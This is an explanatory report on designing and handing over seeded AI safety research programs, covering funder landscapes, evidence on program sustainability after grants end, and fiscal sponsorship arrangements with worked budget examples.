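# Designing seeded AI safety research programs for handover to durable institutions

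## What a seeded research program is and who pays for it

A seeded research program is a set of people and projects that a funder starts on one research question because little work on it exists. In AI safety, a single foundation often pays for the whole program, and the work can stop when the first grant ends. Funders who want it to continue plan a handover, the transfer of the program's people, money, legal home or research questions from the first funder or host to others. The natural recipients are durable institutions, such as universities, established nonprofits, public agencies and other bodies that can keep supporting the work after the first funder leaves.

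Many of these programs do alignment research, the search for ways to make AI systems do what people intend without causing harm or escaping human control. This is roughly the definition in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, so some researchers study problems that barely appear in current products.

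### Starting work on a neglected question

When hardly anyone works on a question, a funder has few applicants, so it first spends money on finding more. Small grants let individuals try an idea for a few months, fellowships pay newcomers to work under a mentor, and workshops introduce researchers from neighboring fields to the problem. If something promising turns up, the funder pays a few people to work on it full time. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, began in roughly this way. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalls in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the field was so small a decade ago that the organization mostly funded training programs and early research centers, and left grantees free to try different approaches.

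Berger's main example is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training program for safety researchers. In 2019 it was a side project of students around the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer program to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Coefficient Giving gave the project $250,000. The first cohort under the MATS name had five fellows, and the program had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now has a few dozen staff, takes around 100 scholars in each of several cohorts a year, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Berger, whose wife works at MATS, chose it as an example of success, so it doesn't show how often a first grant of that size leads to nothing.

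Funders also start with an organization they would like to exist and look for someone to found it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post from Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes how staff identify a gap, recruit a founder to fill it and help that founder start quickly. Berger thinks this takes far more labor per dollar at first but can produce better results later. The first grant can be large. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organization took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving now advertises for founders through *Project Tailwind* (2026).

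### An invented program and its budget

Take a program that a single funder supports with $8 million over four years, on one alignment question that few other people study. The program is invented, and its round figures are there to make the arithmetic easy. It spends $2 million a year:

| Item | Number | Cost of each | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 8 | $200,000 | $1,600,000 |
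| Other staff | 2 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Workshops | | | $100,000 |
| Total | | | $2,000,000 |

Salaries make up 95 percent of the budget. It leaves out computing, rent, pay rises and a host organization's fee, most of which a real program would need.

An organization's runway is the number of months it can operate on the money it holds. This program spends about $167,000 a month. If the funder pays all $8 million on the first day, the runway starts at 48 months and falls to 12 by the end of the third year. If the funder pays in yearly installments, the program never holds more than 12 months of money, whatever the funder has promised. Runway can also grow because staff leave. With $1 million left, the program can run for six months with its full team. If three researchers resign, annual spending drops to $1.4 million and the same $1 million lasts about eight and a half months, so the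 accounts look healthier even though the program has lost more than a third of its researchers.

How much of its cash an organization can spend on a program depends on the terms of each gift. The recipient may spend a restricted grant only on the purpose in the grant agreement, here the one research question, but may spend general support on any part of its mission, including rent, reserves or a different line of research. The difference matters most when the program is part of a larger host organization. A host with $5 million in the bank cannot use any of it to pay the program's eight researchers if other donors restricted it all to other projects. Restriction also protects the program, because the host cannot spend the program's own grant on other projects.

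Four years is a long first grant by the field's standards. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which had a January 2026 deadline and covered both projects and general support, typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The invented program's annual cost is at the top of that range, and its grant lasts at least twice as long.

### When the first grant ends

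All ten salaries stop at the end of month 48. Everyone on the team has known the date for years, and those who need the income start looking for other work well before it.

There is good evidence on who leaves first, though it comes from American biomedical labs. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied the R01, the most common research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs for four or five years before coming up for renewal. They looked only at grants that NIH renewed, and compared labs whose new money arrived more than 30 days late with labs whose money arrived on time. Over a fifth of the renewed grants were delayed this long. The researchers identified each lab's members from university payment records and followed them through tax and earnings records.

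In labs with a single R01, a late renewal raised the chance that a member dropped out of US employment by 3 percentage points, an increase of about 40 percent. The increase was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdocs. Tham and colleagues found no effect on employment for faculty, whose longer, university-backed contracts seem to protect them, or for anyone in labs with several R01s. About half of the people who dropped out appear to have left the country permanently. Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that much of the harm happens early. One lab head described a technician who started looking for work during a gap and had already moved to a new job when the money came.

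A seeded program resembles the worst-placed of these labs because it has one grant, mostly young researchers and no permanent posts. For a program of eight researchers, 6.1 points is about half a person. But that measure leaves out anyone who took another job in the United States, and a small program also loses a researcher who moves to an AI company. Alignment researchers probably have better-paid alternatives than biologists do, so a funding gap would hurt them less, but they would leave sooner. Every lab in the study also got its money eventually, while a program whose only funder has left may never get any.

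A replacement funder, meanwhile, lacks the knowledge that the first funder's staff have gained from years of reports and private conversations. Coefficient Giving's recruiters list such private information about grantees among the attractions of working there. Few independent experts can vouch for the results either, because the question was neglected to begin with.

Assessment is also slow, at least in public agencies. Tham and colleagues cite official guidance from one NIH institute that an application that succeeds on the first attempt typically takes 8 to 20 months to lead to an award. On that timetable, the invented program would have to apply between month 28 and month 40 to have new money by month 48. If it applied in month 28, it would have little more than two years of results to show.

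### The money in 2026

Total funding has grown very fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of the largest commitments cover two or three years, so the total committed in a year is not the amount spent that year. Grants from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, a narrower measure, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The team made more than 200 grants that year, averaging less than $800,000 each.

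No other philanthropic funder came close in 2025. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds, largely with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, concentrates on academic research. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, concentrates on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. Smaller sources, such as the Long-Term Future Fund and the online platform Manifund, are open to individuals and very new projects. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that much of the philanthropic money people expect next depends on AI company shares.

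The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a new funder. OpenAI announced that the foundation's work on AI model safety would be led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and would pay for independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research. The program had money before it had people to assign it, and the foundation's job advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, is for its founding grantmaker.

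Governments also provide funding. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of public agencies, companies and philanthropies. Later funders, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, brought the total to £27 million. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so even the largest would not cover one year of the invented program.

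Researchers can't rely much on a second round of funding. UK AISI first told applicants in *Our priority research areas* to expect the fund to reopen in summer 2026. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grant schemes. Researchers who had planned to renew their grants that summer had to look for other funding.

### Why a small program can still lose its funding

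Renewing the hypothetical program would cost Coefficient Giving about 0.2% of what it expects to commit in 2026, but funding still isn't assured. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, to back its most important bets, and it names staff time as the main limit on its impact.

Its recruiters expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At that pace, a $2 million renewal competes for the grantmaker's time with grants ten times its size, and it is a poor use of that time unless it takes a tenth as long to examine. Berger says that expanding existing grantees and creating new ones both draw on scarce grantmaker time. One of his AI teams closed an open call for proposals so its staff could spend more time recruiting founders. However, the organization has shortened its reviews, and a typical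 grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, which should help small grantees somewhat.

A commenter on the recruiting post, who has sometimes assessed grants for SFF, disputed that staff time explains the gaps. The commenter named five organizations that could make good use of an extra $10 million, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo. The commenter also argued that SFF's temporary evaluators direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work, so either this is easy and Coefficient Giving could do it too, or SFF is doing harm.

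A team leader at Coefficient Giving replied that a good group can stay short of money for several reasons. It may be trying to diversify its funders, and money from other funders is scarcer. Its plans may be worthwhile but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar for returns. It may have found new uses for money too soon after its last grant for staff to look again. Or it may be waiting for a renewal that nobody is free to investigate. The team leader added that SFF's evaluators mostly respond to applications, whereas designing a new project and finding its founder takes much more time and context.

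Two of those reasons matter especially for a seeded program. Its fixed end date makes a renewal queue dangerous, because salaries stop on that date even if no one has reviewed the renewal application. And a program designed for handover by definition needs the scarcer kind of funding.

More grantmakers would shorten the queue, but they would not settle disagreements about which research is worth doing. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that job and funding incentives work against ambitious safety research, and thanked the people who had tried ambitious directions without success. The researcher who posts as Buck replied that it depends on the direction. Buck was glad of some such work but thought that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside neural networks, had probably been bad for the field because the people doing it could have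 done more useful work instead. Interpretability was for years one of the most popular directions in AI safety. Less popular directions will meet more funders with similar doubts, and in some cases those funders will be right to say no.

Opinion also shifts independently of a program's timeline. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a survey based on 323 documented events across 18 research directions between 2005 and June 2026, found that some directions merged into the mainstream while others faded. It also found that funding and research attention rarely arrived together, and that one tended to trail the other by years. A two-year lag would take up half the life of a program funded for four years.

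## What it means for a research program to last

Four things can outlast a program's first grant. The organization, meaning the legal entity or named unit that employed the team, can survive. The activity can continue, for example a series of experiments, a course or a yearly workshop. The people can stay in the field under new employers. And someone, possibly a person who never met the original team, can keep working on the research question. Programs often keep some of these and lose others, so a claim that a program survived means little unless the speaker says which one they mean.

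### How the four come apart

Some of the clearest cases come from an earlier attempt to build an academic subject, nonprofit management. Between 1997 and 2002 the W.K. Kellogg Foundation, a large American charity, paid universities and a few other bodies to start or expand programs in the subject. *Assessing Philanthropic Impact* (Weber and Long, 2021) traced what had happened to the American grantees about twenty years later.

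Case Western Reserve University closed its Mandel Center in 2012, although Weber and Long count it among the extremely successful programs. Two of the university's schools divided the center's nonprofit programs between them, so the work continued without the center. At Johns Hopkins University, the organization survived but changed its subject. Kellogg had paid the university's Institute for Policy Studies to write teaching material on cooperation between nonprofits, businesses and governments, and in 2012 the institute became an Institute for Health and Social Policy in the school of public health.

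Yale University's Program on Nonprofit Organizations, the oldest academic program for research on nonprofits, now offers only limited programming. Yet scholars who trained there still shape the field's research agenda and lead its main associations. The program would be a disappointment if judged by its current size, but one of the best results in the group if judged by its alumni. Kellogg's share of the credit is unclear, because its grant to Yale paid for work on managing faith-based organizations.

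Suppose the funder of the invented $8 million alignment program looks again in month 72, two years after its grant ended:

| What may survive | What the funder finds |
|---|---|
| Organization | It closed in month 50 |
| Activity | A university still runs the workshops, which took 5% of the old budget |
| Careers | Five of the eight researchers still do alignment research |
| Research question | Two of those five work on it, and so does one newcomer |

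The funder could truthfully describe this as a closure or as a success. AI safety organizations tend to publish figures about themselves that measure careers. For example, the share of MATS alumni who work in the field doesn't show whether anyone continued the projects those alumni began in the program.

A funder who started a program because a question was neglected should care most about the question, and about the other three mainly because they help someone keep working on it. Even then, the work may end for a good reason. *The sustainability of new programs and innovations* (Wiltsey Stirman, Kimberly and colleagues, 2012) points out that organizations sometimes drop a practice because they have found a better one. Researchers can also answer a question, or learn that it rested on a mistake.

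### New grants and regular budgets

Researchers who study what happens to programs after their grants end, mostly in health and education, call continued existence "sustainability," but they have never agreed on exactly what it includes. In *Planning for the sustainability of community-based health programs*, Shediac-Rizkallah and Bone (1998) complained of the lack of consensus and offered a framework that many later researchers adopted. It separates continued benefits, activities and capacity. In a research program, the benefits would be findings and tools that other people use, and the capacity would be trained people who could take the work up again. As late as 2012, Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues reviewed 125 studies and found that almost two-thirds did not define sustainability.

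Institutionalization is narrower than sustainability because it requires the host to pay for an activity from its own regular budget. A program that moves from one outside grant to another is sustained, but its host has not institutionalized it. Lechuga (2010), in *Sustainability of Foundation-Funded Grant Programs Beyond Initial Funding*, uses a stricter definition, which requires the host to adopt the whole program unaltered, and treats this as one of several ways to sustain a program.

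Cobian, Stephen and colleagues (2026) used a looser test in *Institutionalizing grant-funded interventions*, a study of BUILD, a US government program to train biomedical researchers from a wider range of backgrounds. They counted an activity as moving toward institutionalization if the university already paid for it or for its staff, if another office or department had absorbed it, or if it had grown to reach a larger share of students or faculty. They classed activities that depended on new outside grants separately, as moving toward sustainability, and these were more common.

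If a second foundation gives the invented program $4 million for two more years, all ten salaries continue, but the program faces the same problem in month 72. If a university instead puts two of the researchers on its permanent budget, at a total of $400,000 a year, it has institutionalized only a fifth of the program. That fifth no longer depends on a grant renewal, but it does depend on the university's finances, and a dean could still cut it from the budget.

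### How often funded programs continue

Published survival rates run from under 10 percent to over 80 percent, largely because researchers count different things.

At the high end, *Sustainment of Tobacco Use Treatment Programs Across National Cancer Institute–Designated Cancer Centers* surveyed 52 American cancer centers after federal funding for their programs to help patients quit smoking had ended. Of the 47 that replied, 39 (83 percent) still offered treatment. If the five that did not reply had all stopped, the rate would be 75 percent. Supporting work continued less often, with only 68 percent of the centers that still offered treatment also reporting their outcomes.

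*Rates of sustainment in the Universal Stages of Implementation Completion* used a harder test, requiring a site to keep a program going for two years. Of the sites that had begun delivering a program, about 25 or 37 percent passed, depending on whether the two years started when the site opened or when it proved competent. Of all the sites that had set out to adopt a program, fewer than 10 percent passed. Both calculations left out active sites that had not yet reached two years, so the true rates could differ.

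An easier test is whether any part of the program remains. *A cross-case analysis of developing program sustainability and institutionalization in early stages* (Cobian and Ramos, 2021) cites an older review of health programs in which 60 percent or more of sites kept at least some of their activities. The invented alignment program would pass this test on its workshops alone, even with every researcher gone.

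Partial survival is the usual outcome. Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues found it more common than full survival, even among programs that had once been fully in place. In studies where independent observers checked the work, fewer than half of the practitioners still carried out the program to a high standard. Many of the other studies relied on people's reports about their own programs, which tend to be too favorable.

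Good results don't seem to do much to keep a program going, at least in schools. *The sustainability of public health interventions in schools* (Herlitz, MacIntyre and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 18 health programs and found none that continued in full. One disappeared completely, and some schools or staff kept parts of the other 17. The review found no relationship between evidence that a program worked and whether it lasted. That should worry a funder who expects strong research to attract later funding, although a school choosing health lessons is very different from a foundation choosing research.

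### Twenty years after the Kellogg grants

Kellogg's Building Bridges Initiative is unusual because researchers studied it so long after the funding ended. It cost $13.5 million over five years and supported 27 organizations, 19 in the United States and eight in Latin America. Weber and Long give an average of $1 million per grantee, but the total works out to $500,000 each. The foundation wanted to improve how nonprofits were run by strengthening the university programs that train their managers. Grantees had to form leadership teams of academics and people working in nonprofits, and the foundation brought the teams together regularly.

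Weber and Long's account of the 19 American grantees gives these totals:

| Outcome | Number | Grantees |
|---|---|---|
| Program ended or cut back | 3 | California State University at Los Angeles, High Point, Yale |
| Funded unit closed | 2 | Case Western Reserve, University of Texas at San Antonio |
| Organization changed its focus | 3 | Harvard, Johns Hopkins, a training consortium in St. Louis |
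| Still offering programs | 11 | Including Indiana, Arizona State, Northwestern |

Eleven of 19, or 58 percent, were "still offering programs", but that can mean very little. Kellogg paid Western Michigan University to develop a new way of teaching nonprofit management together with local training providers. The evidence that this approach survived is the university's current major and two minors in public and nonprofit administration.

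The centers with the best outcomes also received more than one Kellogg grant. Indiana University's Center on Philanthropy became a full school in 2012, and Arizona State's center grew into a larger one in 2008. Weber and Long present both as examples of institutionalization. But Indiana's center had already received the largest grant in an earlier Kellogg program, whose awards went up to $5.75 million. In 2006, four years after Building Bridges ended, Kellogg gave another $7.5 million to an alliance of Indiana, Arizona State and a third university. So neither center is evidence of what happens when the first funder leaves after five years.

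Weber and Long drew on grantee reports, foundation documents and 12 interviews. They say the interviews, held in 2020, covered 11 of the 19 American teams. They wrote to every academic participant they could find and interviewed those who answered. They acknowledge that people who agree to discuss a grant two decades later are probably committed to the subject, and that memories that old are unreliable. They list no interviewees from High Point or California State University at Los Angeles, where the funded programs seem to have disappeared. Long used to work at Kellogg, and some of the documents are his own internal reports on the initiative.

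Those connections make the study's main criticism more credible. Institutionalization was one of the initiative's seven stated targets, yet the grants did not require universities to commit long-term money of their own, or help them raise any. By 2001 grantees had raised $3.1 million from outside sources, and their universities had contributed office space, tuition waivers and time off from teaching, but much of that support could end as easily as the Kellogg grants. Weber and Long conclude that the foundation should have chosen applicants whose universities already supported their work from core funds, and should have considered asking for a plan to continue the work.

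They also warn that when one energetic professor or administrator creates a program without ties to a department's main work, the university may drop it after that person leaves. Small, community-minded institutions were among the most successful grantees, partly because fewer traditions stood in their way. Many seeded AI safety programs also begin with one energetic founder, so the warning seems likely to apply to them.

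### What universities chose to keep

BUILD shows the choices universities face as a large grant runs out. From 2014, NIH gave more than $350 million to ten undergraduate institutions that had little NIH money and many low-income students. They knew from the start that the funding could last no more than ten years. To receive funding for the second five years, they had to submit a plan for sustaining each activity and rely less on the grant every year.

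Stephen, Cobian and colleagues (2026), in *Sustaining grant-funded programs*, interviewed 240 faculty members, staff and administrators in 2022 about what would remain after grant funding ended. Undergraduate research training, training for faculty mentors and changes to the curriculum were the most likely to last. Interviewees at every site expected to keep some new courses or other curriculum changes. Two sites had made it standard for every department's faculty search to include trained "search advocates," who check that hiring is fair, partly because a rule costs little to maintain.

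The expensive parts were harder to keep. All the sites wanted to continue their scholar programs, which offered research experience, mentoring, scholarships and stipends. Three had funding from their own institutions for a new group of students each year, and three more planned smaller versions on outside grants. (Cobian and colleagues, drawing on the same site visits, count four with institutional funding, one of them a partner university.) Most sites were ending the small grants that let faculty start research projects, and their separate grant-writing courses and writing retreats.

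Money had the most influence on what survived. One university had lost 25 percent and then 11 percent of its funding within three years, and a leader there asked whether it should fire faculty to keep a BUILD staff position. Another found a way to support 20 scholars a year, half with the overhead it collects on research grants and half with money from the provost's office. Stephen and colleagues report that it also helped to move activities into existing offices, which nine of the ten sites did and which spread the cost of staff and space. Other helpful conditions were support from senior administrators and science faculty, and a match with the university's strategic plan. For example, sites that wanted to become research universities had their own reasons to keep undergraduate research going.

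Leadership changes could undo this support. One site's director was dealing with its third or fourth president and its fourth provost. Cobian and colleagues describe a site that prepared for turnover by putting commitments in written agreements and making involvement with BUILD part of the incoming provost's job description.

These interviews took place two years before the funding ended, so most of the results are expectations, and some have already proved wrong. Several sites had applied for other NIH training grants to keep their student programs running, and those that won them learned of cuts in 2025. Their programs had been sustained but not institutionalized, so they still depended on the same agency's decisions.

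Lechuga's study looked back at much smaller programs. In 2000 the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation began offering liberal arts colleges five-year grants for faculty career development. About half of the resulting programs stopped when the grants ended, and some colleges kept only parts of theirs. Several of the components that people found most helpful were too expensive to continue.

Lechuga studied four selective colleges and identified eight influences on whether a program lasted. Four concerned the program: whether it met a need of the college, how many people it reached, how well it worked, and how far it had become part of campus life. The other four were the college's circumstances, planning for continuation, a committed leader, and the college's ability to learn from experience. Most of this agrees with the BUILD findings. But four colleges are too few to separate the effects of eight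 influences, especially since a program with a committed leader probably also has better planning.

### The missing comparison group

None of these three studies compared funded programs with similar programs that received no grant, so none can show that the funding caused anything to last. The problem is serious for Kellogg because the subject was already growing quickly. Weber and Long cite counts of 17 university programs in nonprofit management in 1990 and 76 in 1997, the year the initiative began. Some of the 11 survivors might well exist today even without Kellogg's money. A better study would also follow universities that applied and narrowly missed a grant.

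The advice in these studies needs comparison groups too. Weber and Long recommend requiring grantees to promise internal funding. This is sensible, but nobody has measured its effect, and Weber and Long could not, because none of the Kellogg grantees had to make such a promise. BUILD has the opposite problem. Every site had to write a sustainability plan to get its second award, so there were no sites without the requirement to compare them with. People whose program survived also tend to remember a determined leader, and a study based mostly on their accounts can't show how many determined leaders failed.

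This weakness is common in the wider literature. Of the 125 studies that Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues reviewed, only seven were experiments comparing different ways of training people or introducing a program. Tham and colleagues' study of late NIH renewals had a comparison group, but it provides little evidence about which kind of host keeps a program running.

### How much of this applies to AI safety

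Kellogg, BUILD and Mellon all funded work at colleges and universities, much of it teaching or training. A course fits a university's ordinary business because students pay tuition and departments need something to teach them, whereas full-time alignment researchers bring in no tuition. The BUILD results suggest that a university would absorb an alignment course long before it absorbed a team of eight researchers costing $1.6 million a year. Small research grants were among the first things most BUILD sites gave up.

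Many AI safety organizations are independent nonprofits funded by donations, with little or no permanent budget to support a program. When one of them takes over a seeded program, the program gains an experienced host and perhaps a wider set of donors, but every salary still depends on grants. Institutionalization in the strict sense requires a host with regular income, such as a university, a public agency or a company.

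The four kinds of survival are harder to count when researchers move to AI companies. After a program closes, a researcher who joins one may keep working on the same question with far more computing power but publish nothing about it, or may move to a commercial product within a year. The funder would have to ask former staff what they work on, because a list of their employers wouldn't show this.

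The Kellogg study's twenty-year horizon is poorly suited to AI safety. An alignment question can become unimportant within a few years as AI systems change, and a center built to last for decades could then keep good researchers on the wrong problem. The study's findings about host universities probably transfer better, because any university can run short of money or replace its provost. Before making the first grant, a funder can examine the host's budget and ask who besides the program's founder supports the work.

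## Fiscal sponsorship under another charity's legal status

New research programs often have no university or established nonprofit behind them. Many American foundations give only to charities that are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, and applying for that status can be slow and expensive. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that receives and manages money for a project that lacks this status, so the project can accept grants without applying for it.

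*Fiscal Sponsorship* (Colvin, 1993) described six legal forms of the arrangement, and American lawyers still use its labels. The term "fiscal sponsorship" does not appear in the tax code or Treasury regulations, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 9721, Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). The practice rests on guidance and rulings from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and on lawyers' conventions.

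If a donor gives money to a charity on the understanding that the charity will pass it to a particular person, the IRS treats the donation as a gift to that person, and the donor gets no tax deduction. The sponsor must therefore control the money and answer for how the project spends it. Colvin objected to the older name "fiscal agent" because an agent takes instructions, while a sponsor must be in charge.

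Unlike a sponsored project, a charity that receives an ordinary grant holds the money in its own name, and its board decides how to run the work. Donor-advised funds also use an intermediary charity, but the donor recommends which organizations it should pay, whereas in fiscal sponsorship the people who want to do the project usually find the sponsor and raise the money.

Employment by a university is a closer comparison, since a university also holds grants and employs the researchers who spend them. Takagi (2016) explains in *Fiscal Sponsorship* that a project inside a sponsor is legally much like any other program of that charity, except that its leaders may have a contractual right to move it to another nonprofit. University researchers don't normally have a contractual right to move a whole program.

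### One grant, from funder to report

Suppose the funder of the hypothetical alignment program pays $2 million for one year of work through a sponsor that employs the staff and charges an 8 percent fee.

1. The funder signs a grant agreement with the sponsor, which is the legal recipient. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *How to Make Grants to Fiscally Sponsored Projects* complains that even some very large funders name the project instead, which can expose them to penalty taxes.
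2. The sponsor keeps its fee of $160,000, leaving $1.84 million.
3. The sponsor records the $1.84 million as a restricted fund, so charitable trust law as well as the grant agreement limits how it can spend the money.
4. The sponsor pays the eight researchers and two other staff through its own payroll, and pays suppliers directly.
5. The sponsor sends accounts to the program's leader and reports to the funder. Under Code for Science & Society's *Fiscal Sponsorship Fees*, for example, projects get monthly financial reports, and an outside firm audits the accounts every year.

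The program's budget did not allow for a fee, so it is $160,000 short, which is most of a researcher's salary. The funder would have to pay about $2.17 million to cover the full $2 million of costs.

### The two main forms

In comprehensive sponsorship, which Colvin called Model A, the project becomes part of the sponsor. In a preapproved grant relationship, his Model C, the project is a separate person or organization that receives grants from the sponsor.

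| | Comprehensive (Model A) | Preapproved grant (Model C) |
|---|---|---|
| Employs the staff | Sponsor | Project |
| Owns equipment, data and copyrights | Sponsor, unless the contract provides otherwise | Project |
| Bears liability for debts and lawsuits | Sponsor | Project |
| Files the project's taxes | Sponsor | Project |
| Can end the arrangement | Usually either side, on the contract's terms | Usually either side; the sponsor can also stop paying if the project breaks the grant agreement |

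Comprehensive sponsorship suits the invented program better because the program has ten employees and no legal body to employ them. In return, the sponsor owns all the money the program's leaders raise and anything the team produces. Superbloom's *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026) states that intellectual property usually goes to the sponsor by default, unless a written agreement provides otherwise. For an alignment team, this could include its code, datasets and unpublished papers.

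A preapproved grant leaves all of that with the project, but the steps must follow a set order. The project first applies to the sponsor in writing. The sponsor's board checks that the work fits the sponsor's charitable purposes and approves it, and the two sign a grant agreement. No one asks donors for money until the agreement is signed. As donations arrive, the sponsor pays them out as grants, and the project reports on what it spent and achieved. The sponsor is liable for choosing the project sensibly, paying it and monitoring it, but ordinarily not for its debts or misconduct.

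If the sponsor just forwards checks, the IRS can ignore its role. The donor may then lose the deduction, and the sponsor may lose its tax exemption. Funders can cause this problem by requiring the sponsor to pay a particular group. The Nonprofit Law Blog advises funders to restrict the grant to the project's charitable purposes and let the sponsor choose the recipient.

Colvin recommends a grant agreement that commits the money to the project but lets the sponsor give it to other people if the original team doesn't perform. The team could therefore lose its funding, but a funder who cares mainly about the research question might welcome this, because the money stays committed to that question even if the founder leaves. The arrangement only helps if the sponsor can find someone else to do the work, and on a neglected question there may be nobody.

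Congress may soon raise the penalties for sponsors that pass money through improperly. In July 2026 a House committee approved a bill on fiscal sponsorship by 23 votes to 15, according to Rep. Lloyd Smucker's *Smucker Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act Advances Through Ways and Means Committee* (2026). The Nonprofit Law Blog's *HR 9721* (2026) explains that the bill would tax charities 20 percent of any money they improperly passed through, and 100 percent if they failed to correct the mistake in time. Sponsors would also have to disclose many of their projects and how much money each received. The post argues that the bill's definitions are confused, and that the disclosure rules would cover comprehensive sponsorship but probably not most preapproved grants.

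Nonprofit leaders have asked legislators to withdraw and rework the bill, according to Adler & Colvin's *H.R. 9721 Fiscal Sponsorship in the Halls of Congress* (2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January 2027. But the Treasury has separately announced that it will change Form 990, the annual return charities file, to collect information on who runs sponsored projects and who controls their money.

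### Sponsors that AI safety projects use

Ashgro is a US charity that sponsors AI safety projects, generally in the comprehensive form. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, it hires the project lead as an employee, handles accounting, legal work and tax compliance, and runs an online portal where leads can see how much money they have left. Ashgro describes a typical client as an independent researcher with a grant or a new five-person policy group. The invented program has twice as many people as that policy group, so it might already be large for Ashgro.

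Convergence Analysis does its own AI safety research and hosts a few outside teams. In *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, it offers to hold grants, pay staff and file returns for programs that spend at least $100,000 a year, and promises a decision within two weeks of a first call.

Anti Entropy, another charity, runs a sponsorship program called SparkWell for projects that intend to become independent. *Announcing SparkWell* describes tracks of 6, 12 and 24 months, and one of its first projects, AI Safety Brazil, was on the 24-month track. Of these sponsors, Anti Entropy comes closest to offering handover as a paid service. SparkWell's *Fees* lists help with forming a board, setting up a new legal entity and transferring assets, plus up to six months of support after the project leaves.

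Manifund lets donors give money to projects or to people who choose projects for them. Many recipients couldn't otherwise take money from a donor-advised fund. Manifund explains in *Ways to give* that it takes a cut of donations instead of raising its own operating money because the fee tests whether donors find its work worth the cost.

| Sponsor | Published fee | Charged on |
|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Typically 5–10% | Money received |
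| Convergence Analysis | About 7% | Money spent |
| SparkWell | 7%, at least $10,000 in total | Money received |
| Manifund | 5% | Donations |

The last column matters when a project leaves early. If the invented program received all $8 million on the first day, a sponsor charging 7 percent of money received would take $560,000 at once, while one charging 7 percent of spending would have taken $280,000 after two years. A program that expects to become independent halfway through its grant should prefer the fee on spending, or ask for part of the fee back when it leaves.

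### How common sponsorship is

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes the grants it recommends and the receiving charity for each. In its 2026 round, the receiving charity for about 40 of 115 entries is neither the project's own organization nor a university. Ashgro is the receiving charity for six of these. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports outside research groups, is listed for another six, not counting the grant for its own work.

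These figures are rough because the list doesn't show the legal form of each arrangement, and some entries may be the receiving charity's own programs. SFF funds many small and new groups, which need sponsors more than established ones do, so a third is probably too high for the field as a whole.

Several projects in earlier rounds have since left or changed sponsors. Timaeus, an interpretability research group, received its 2024 grant through Ashgro and its 2025 grant through its own corporation. Apollo, Epoch AI (a research group) and IAPS (a policy institute) once received money through the nonprofit Rethink Priorities, and all three appear under their own names in 2026. The Safe AI Forum was at another nonprofit, FAR.AI, in 2024 and has since left. The Agent Foundations Field Network switched sponsors between 2025 and 2026.

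Others stay with a sponsor for years. AI Standards Lab had the same receiving charity in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group for which SFF recommended over $1 million in 2024 alone, received its grants through Founders Pledge, Inc. in 2024 and 2025 and through Founders Pledge, Ltd. in 2026. So even a fairly large organization can use a sponsor long term.

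### When independence becomes cheaper

Above some budget, running an independent charity is cheaper than using a sponsor, because the sponsor's fee grows with the project's budget while many of the costs of independence don't grow much. An organization of ten people needs an audit, insurance, payroll and legal advice, just as one of fifteen does.

For the invented program, assume a fee of 8 percent and fixed costs of $240,000 a year for independence. On a $2 million budget the fee is $160,000, so the program saves $80,000 a year by staying with the sponsor. The two options cost the same when 8 percent of the budget equals $240,000:

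$240,000 ÷ 0.08 = $3,000,000

The program would have to grow by half before independence saved it any money. But the answer depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Fee | Break-even budget if fixed costs are $120,000 | Break-even budget if fixed costs are $240,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.4 million | $4.8 million |
| 8% | $1.5 million | $3.0 million |
| 10% | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| 15% | $0.8 million | $1.6 million |

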